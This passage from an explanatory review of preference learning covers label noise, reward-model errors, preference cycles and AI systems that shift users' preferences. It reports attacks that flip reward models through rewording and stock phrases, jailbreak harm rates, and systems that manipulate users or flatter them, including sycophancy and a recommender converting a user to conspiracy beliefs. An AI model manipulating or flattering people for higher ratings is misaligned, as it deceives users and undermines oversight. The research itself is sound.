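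Wu's participants compared answers from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data set in which researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. Wu's participants agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance. This may be partly because they were asked a different question. The original workers had judged some of the data only on which answer was more harmful, while Wu asked which was better.

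Replacing people with language models has problems of its own. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, and the others accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But when Wu stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91% of the time.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of its 160,800 labels. The *margin* is the average gap between a model's scores for the labelled winner and loser in new pairs, and *accuracy* is how often the winner scores higher. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion parameters took about 33%. Accuracy changed little, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10%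 of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry model, which infers scores from pairwise choices, predicts that random labelling errors narrow the gap between two scores before they change the order. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, the model scores A 1.10 higher than B. If a random 30% of the labels are then reversed, A wins 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.41. With enough data, A keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

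Developers can compensate for smaller margins if every margin shrinks by the same proportion. If all of them halved, for example, developers could halve the penalty for drifting from the original language model. But large margins shrink more than small ones. If people choose A 99% of the time, the same errors reduce the margin from 4.6 to 0.83, which makes a terrible answer look mediocre.

Errors on close calls did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest pairs and 20% when the errors were random. This is worrying because people waver most on close calls. However, Wu reversed every close pair, whereas someone who guesses gets only half of them wrong.

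To test whether the damage would affect users, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though the scores the corrupted model gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

The "gold" judge in this test was the reward model trained on the same data before Wu added errors, so the test can measure the effect of those errors but not of the ones already in HH-RLHF. Wu infers from the 63% agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers that 10 to 15% of the original labels were noise. That estimate looks too low. If both groups made errors equally often and independently, each must have been wrong at least 24% of the time to agree so rarely. The error rate would be lower if some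 disagreements reflected differences in taste.

Serious labelling errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, that people found only when they inspected the data by hand, months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### When the reward model is at fault

A reward model can also be unreliable when people are reliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines four reward models, including two that do very well on a standard benchmark. One of its methods finds the words that most affect a model's score, has GPT-4o rephrase them, and repeats this until the model prefers the other answer. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The model at first preferred a reply that suggested breathing exercises over one that said it was glad the user enjoyed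 drinking. After light rewording of both replies, it preferred the second.

Another method adds stock phrases to the answers. One model correctly favoured 2 August 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, but switched to 4 July after the researchers added a warning to the right answer and an assurance of safety to the wrong one.

The paper's definition of instability requires the human ranking to stay the same. That is plausible for synonyms but less so for the warning, since a reader might sensibly trust an answer less when it comes with one. The rewording method also searches until it finds a flip, so the results show that such rewordings exist but don't measure how often ordinary ones cause flips. But even rare weaknesses can matter, because reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores highest.

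More consistent labels might not fix this fault. Correcting the scores without retraining the reward model restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of cases with stock phrases, but in only 21% to 82% of cases with rewording.

Reward models can also consistently differ from people in one direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models correctly predicted users' clear preferences 59% of the time on average, and favoured personalised answers more often than the users did. A model trained on such users' choices was right 73% of the time.

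### Which judgements can developers rely on?

Defenders of current practice often argue that people judge clear differences in quality consistently, and that the remaining noise averages out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the first claim for many tasks. In the summarisation project, labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

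Descriptive judgements also seem stable. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. By contrast, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked crowdworkers to judge a more abstract quality, whether an assistant supports human agency. Their agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

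A preference that feels clear to the labeller may still be unstable. In the three-day retest, people chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

There is good evidence that random noise in human judgements averages out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people where they preferred advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. The pooled preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. Training a reward model also averages out some of the noise. Anthropic's largest reward model learned from crowdworkers' labels, yet it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

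Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, and comparing two halves of a data set wouldn't reveal them, because they would appear in both. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, presumably because they seldom checked the links. The ratings of the reactor requests may be another example, if the wording misled people. A reliable average also doesn't reveal what a particular person wants.

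The defence is therefore strongest for obvious differences in quality, and for the average opinion of many people asked the same question in the same form. It is weaker for close calls with only one label each, for value judgements that change with the question's wording, and for qualities that labellers can't easily check. Close calls are likely to become more common as AI models improve, because labellers will more often be choosing between two good answers. In 2022, Anthropic's reward models were already less accurate at comparing two high-scoring answers.

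## How can a system learn preferences that are inconsistent or keep changing?

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is asking or what the alternatives are. That score can mislead when people disagree, hardly care which answer they get, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers have proposed methods for each problem. A system can also keep up with slow changes in taste by relying on people's recent choices. Learning preferences is hardest when the system itself changes people's tastes.

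### A range of scores instead of one

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on users' choices therefore learns to favour answers that leave the grant out. Family income is an example of "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's data. Moods, biases and different readings of the instructions are other examples.

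Suppose reading about the grant is worth 20 points to 20% of users and −1 point to the other 80%. Mentioning it is then worth an average of 3.2 points per user (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of comparisons favour an answer that leaves it out, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 lower. The comparisons record how many people prefer each answer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, however much of it there is.

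They also prove that if every pair of answers is equally common in the data, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who would choose it over another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Under this rule, labellers, like voters, can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version the range is a bell curve, and the model predicts that

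P(A chosen over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. Helpful instructions have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, because some labellers consider them dangerous, while a polite refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that 63% of people will choose the instructions. But a cautious developer can rank answers by the score that they fall below only 1% of the time, which is about −5 for the instructions and −0.2 for the refusal.

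Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They hid from the model which question the labellers had answered. They then checked how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with labellers about helpfulness |
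|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the mean | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the bottom 1% | 13% | 66% |

Learning a range of scores made the model safer only when the researchers also set it to be cautious. But the range did reveal that the data mixed two questions. The answers explained 53% to 63% of the variation in scores when the model learned from one question at a time, but only 41% when it learned from both.

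Caution is harder to apply to the college chatbot. If leaving the grant out counts as 0 for everyone, the worst result of mentioning it is −1, so a cautious system leaves it out. If mentioning it counts as 0 for everyone, the worst result of leaving it out is −20, so a cautious system mentions it. The differences between the two answers are the same under both scorings, so users' choices can't show which scoring to use.

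A later paper, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), models each answer's uncertain score as a probability distribution and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. But such a distribution doesn't show which labellers hold which views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of labeller, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

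Suppose half the people in one town rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another town, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits fifty-fifty in both towns, so anonymous comparisons look identical. Asking each person to rank all three answers, or linking several comparisons from the same person, would reveal the difference.

### Preferences that go in circles

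Pooled choices can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this kind. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three answers the same score.

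The scores also depend on which comparisons developers collect. If comparisons involving C are twice as common as those between A and B, B scores about a third of a point higher than A, although two-thirds of people prefer A. This happens because B usually beats C, and C appears often. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on the data in this way whenever a Bradley–Terry model can't fit people's preferences exactly.

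They replace the reward model with a general preference model, a network that takes both answers as input together and predicts the probability that people will prefer the first. It can represent the cycle correctly, with a probability of two-thirds for each pair. But no answer in the cycle is best, so reinforcement learning has nothing to maximise in the usual way.

Munos and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game. Two players each choose an answer, or a mixture of answers, and each player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers that player's answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture that no other strategy beats more than half the time. In the example, this mixture gives A, B and C each a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers C, it wins one-third of the time when it answers A, two-thirds when it answers B and half when it answers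 C, which averages 50%.

The difference matters most when the groups are nearly equal in size. If 36% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two groups make up 32% each, A gets the highest Bradley–Terry score. A system that maximised the score would always answer A, even though 64% of people prefer C to A. The Nash solution changes only slightly, to 36% A, 28% B and 36% C.

This is a fair compromise if the system has no information about who is asking, but a poor one if it could get some. Someone whose favourite is C would get it only 36% of the time, while an assistant that had her ranking could always give it to her. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes in a similar example that the Bradley–Terry assumption would be valid if the data came from one person.

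More recent work has made these methods more practical. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that simple self-play, where a model trains against itself, can be unstable. It proposes a more stable version, proves that it converges, and applies it to language models.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a flaw in an earlier general preference model, which represented each answer by a list of numbers. For any fixed length of list, some cycles leave no room for an answer that beats everything in the cycle. Their own model adds the two kinds of preference together:

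log-odds of choosing A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic part

The cyclic part cancels out when averaged over the alternatives, so an answer that beats all the others gets a high score, whatever cycle they form. This method raised a small language model's result on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23%. One would expect a modest gain if cycles are as rare as they seemed in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena.

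A formula can fit a cycle in people's choices without explaining what caused it. In Xing's example of uneven attention, labellers skimmed the best answer, A, because it was long. Huang and colleagues' formula can fit their choices exactly, with a cyclic part of 0.33 for each pair. But it scores a worse answer, B, 0.13 above A, and it represents the effect of skimming as a real cycle in what the labellers want.

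Cycles can also arise when language models do the labelling. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models their choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, each representing a different set of values. According to the paper, a model this complex is liable to be unidentifiable, meaning that different mixtures could fit the same choices.

### Using the time people take

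A single choice shows which option someone prefers but gives little indication of how strongly. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to estimate that strength. Their system is meant for people unlike those it was trained on. It takes a few of a new person's choices as input and predicts her next one without retraining, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

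They assume a standard model of decisions in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option. Strong preferences reach a threshold sooner. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, this gives

score of A − score of B = average choice / (2 × average time)

with time measured in the model's own units.

| Score difference | Chooses A | Average time |
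|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.10 |

When the difference increases from 3 to 5, the share choosing A rises by only four percentage points, but the average time falls by about a third. When it increases from 0 to 1, the time hardly changes. If this model is right, a slow answer indicates that a preference is weak but gives little information about how weak.

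Sun and colleagues claim that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is impossible, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers a simplified single-layer network that must use one fixed linear rule to turn a summary of the choices into a reward function. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the relevant features are known, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough varied choices. The choices therefore contain the necessary information, although extracting it may take more of them or a better method.

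In simulations, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88% on a new kind of person, but lowered it from 93% to 91% on familiar kinds. The researchers also used data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. Given 16 choices from a new group, the system predicted further choices with an accuracy of 71% with response times and 63% without them. Given only four choices, its accuracy was 61% and 58%.

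The theoretical guarantee requires averaging the answers and response times of many people who share the same reward function, so someone has to know in advance which people share one. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people choose as the preference model assumes, rather than improve the model. Participants compared short paths in a delivery game, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50.

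People can make such comparisons in two ways. Suppose two paths both take three moves, and the first collects a coin but ends six moves further from the destination. Someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the first path, which scores −2 against the second's −3. Someone who judges the quality of the driver's decisions will prefer the second, because the detour lowers the final score by 5 points. A learner that assumes the wrong kind of judgement will misinterpret the answer.

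The researchers tried to steer people towards each kind of judgement and compared them with people they had left alone:

| Intervention | People per group | Steered towards points so far | Steered towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Train people in one game, then test them in another | 10 | Clear effect | No effect |
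| Reword the question | 9 | Small effect | No significant effect |

The researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random tunnels, one rewording shifted people's answers significantly towards a model the researchers were not aiming for.

Most of the interventions also helped the learner infer rewards that led to good driving. However, training people to add up points in the same game made the inferred rewards worse, even though their answers fitted the assumed model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because that kind of data is ambiguous. The learner may be able to infer little from the points on two short paths about what lies beyond them.

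Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their game can't test whether this is possible with real values, because participants were told what everything was worth. Someone who has learned to judge a career by the quality of its decisions, for instance, may come to care less about how it turned out. Labellers may also have aims of their own. The researchers cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms.

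### When the system changes the person

An AI system may change people's preferences without anyone intending it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function R evaluates every action. In the paper's model, the reward function is R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action may get different rewards under different values of θ.

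Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. A recommendation system can show him conspiracy videos, which would turn him into a believer. He rates each video at −100 now, but would rate it at +100 as a believer. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first video and gains 100 on each later one. If doing nothing scores 0, converting him gives a higher total from the third video onwards. A system that plans three steps ahead and counts Bob's satisfaction at every step would therefore convert him, even if no one programmed it to spread conspiracy theories.

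Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for a system in this position, and find that each can lead to unwanted influence or make the system too timid to be useful. Five of them show the main difficulties:

| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems reasonable | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | The system gains nothing by making her easier to please | It holds her to wishes she may outgrow |
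| The person at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| The person at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | It pays to convert Bob even with a single video |
| The person as she would have been without the system, weighted by probability | It allows for natural growth | It can't help her improve on that natural path, and may still push her off it |
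| Every version of her, all of whom must find the system at least as good as no system | No version of her loses out | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

A system that relies on the person's present preferences looks safest because it has no direct reason to change them, but it can still change them by accident. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable. Updating the reward model regularly doesn't always help. If Bob is already a believer when developers first ask him what he prefers, the system will keep him one, and he will confirm this preference every time they ask again.

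Judging by Bob's later preferences gives the system even more freedom, because the objections he had before they changed no longer count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) resembles this case, because labellers judge an answer after they have read it. An answer can therefore earn a high score by flattering or misleading the reader. This account predicts sycophancy, which has been a recognised problem in chatbots for years.

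Averaging doesn't remove the conflict. With equal weights, the two Bobs' ratings of each video cancel out, and if the believer's preference were slightly stronger, the average would favour showing the videos. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who adds up a person's past, present and future preferences has to decide how much weight each should get. The person's preferences can't settle this, because they are what is being weighted.

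Shortening the system's planning horizon helps in some cases and does harm in others. Suppose a system loses 100 points by changing someone, then gains 1 extra point a day afterwards. If it looks ahead 90 days, it will leave her alone, but if it looks ahead 110 days, it will change her. A shorter horizon does harm in the case of clickbait, which gains a click today but loses trust later, so only a shortsighted system will choose it.

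Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story behind a model while keeping its numbers can reverse our judgement of it. Suppose the system plays opera to a man who dislikes it at first and then comes to love it. Many people would call that an education. The model doesn't distinguish opera from conspiracy theories, so somebody has to decide which changes in preference are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point more generally. If a system's only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, its success can't show whether it respected their wishes or shaped them.

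These arguments assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. Real systems know much less, which could make deliberate manipulation harder. Carroll and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the moral problem easier, because the conflict remains even with full knowledge. Their examples show that each aim can fail, but not how often. People's attitudes sometimes shift easily, as when Swedish voters defended political answers that experimenters had secretly altered. Researchers have to measure whether a given AI system causes such shifts, preferably by comparing its users with people who did not use it.

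### Norms instead of preferences

Carroll and colleagues describe another user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Both requests are sincere, so the assistant could not work out which to follow just by estimating her preferences more accurately.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that preferences should not be the target of alignment at all. In their view, an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role, just as a good accountant or nurse does more than what the client wants at that moment. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who

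- admits uncertainty about what the person wants, and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another;
- leaves hard choices to her, while making sure that she is well informed;
- lets her values develop without manipulating them;
- takes other people's interests into account, and refuses to help harm them.

Under such a standard, Alice's assistant might remind her of her earlier request, ask whether she has changed her mind, and then order the burger. It would not talk her out of her health worries to get higher ratings from a contented Alice. The standard gives us a reason to object to that kind of influence, which we would lack if we judged the assistant only by her final satisfaction.

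Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers usually ask labellers which answer is more helpful, honest or harmless, not which one they would enjoy, so the labels are evidence about a standard. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but that would not settle whether a chatbot should do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, whatever most users would like.

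Developers have moved further towards written standards, such as Anthropic's constitution and the rubrics that many now use. Written principles have advantages over a reward model's scores because people can read them, argue about them and change them without collecting a new set of comparisons, and the principles don't change with a user's mood.

But someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard. "Respect the user's autonomy" doesn't specify how many times an assistant may remind Alice about her diet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Buyl and others showing that labellers have a lot of discretion in interpreting such principles and often interpret them differently. This fits the low agreement among the crowdworkers who judged whether assistants supported human agency. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this problem, because developers have to check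 its judgments against human ones. Even the system that wrote rubrics for research reports learned mainly from human comparisons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend training assistants on human judgements of ideal assistance, and they say that even a formal theory of moral reasoning would ultimately have to be checked against human judgement. Their proposal changes the question people answer, which can raise agreement, as asking about helpfulness and safety separately did in *Safe RLHF*. The proposal also gives developers a reason to ask the people an AI system affects, not just its users, what the standard should be.

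An assistant that follows a standard still has to learn preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it must learn what each user wants, separately from learning how to help. If Anna's travel assistant follows the rule "book what the client would like, and ask when in doubt", it still has to find out which hotels she likes and recognise when it doesn't know.
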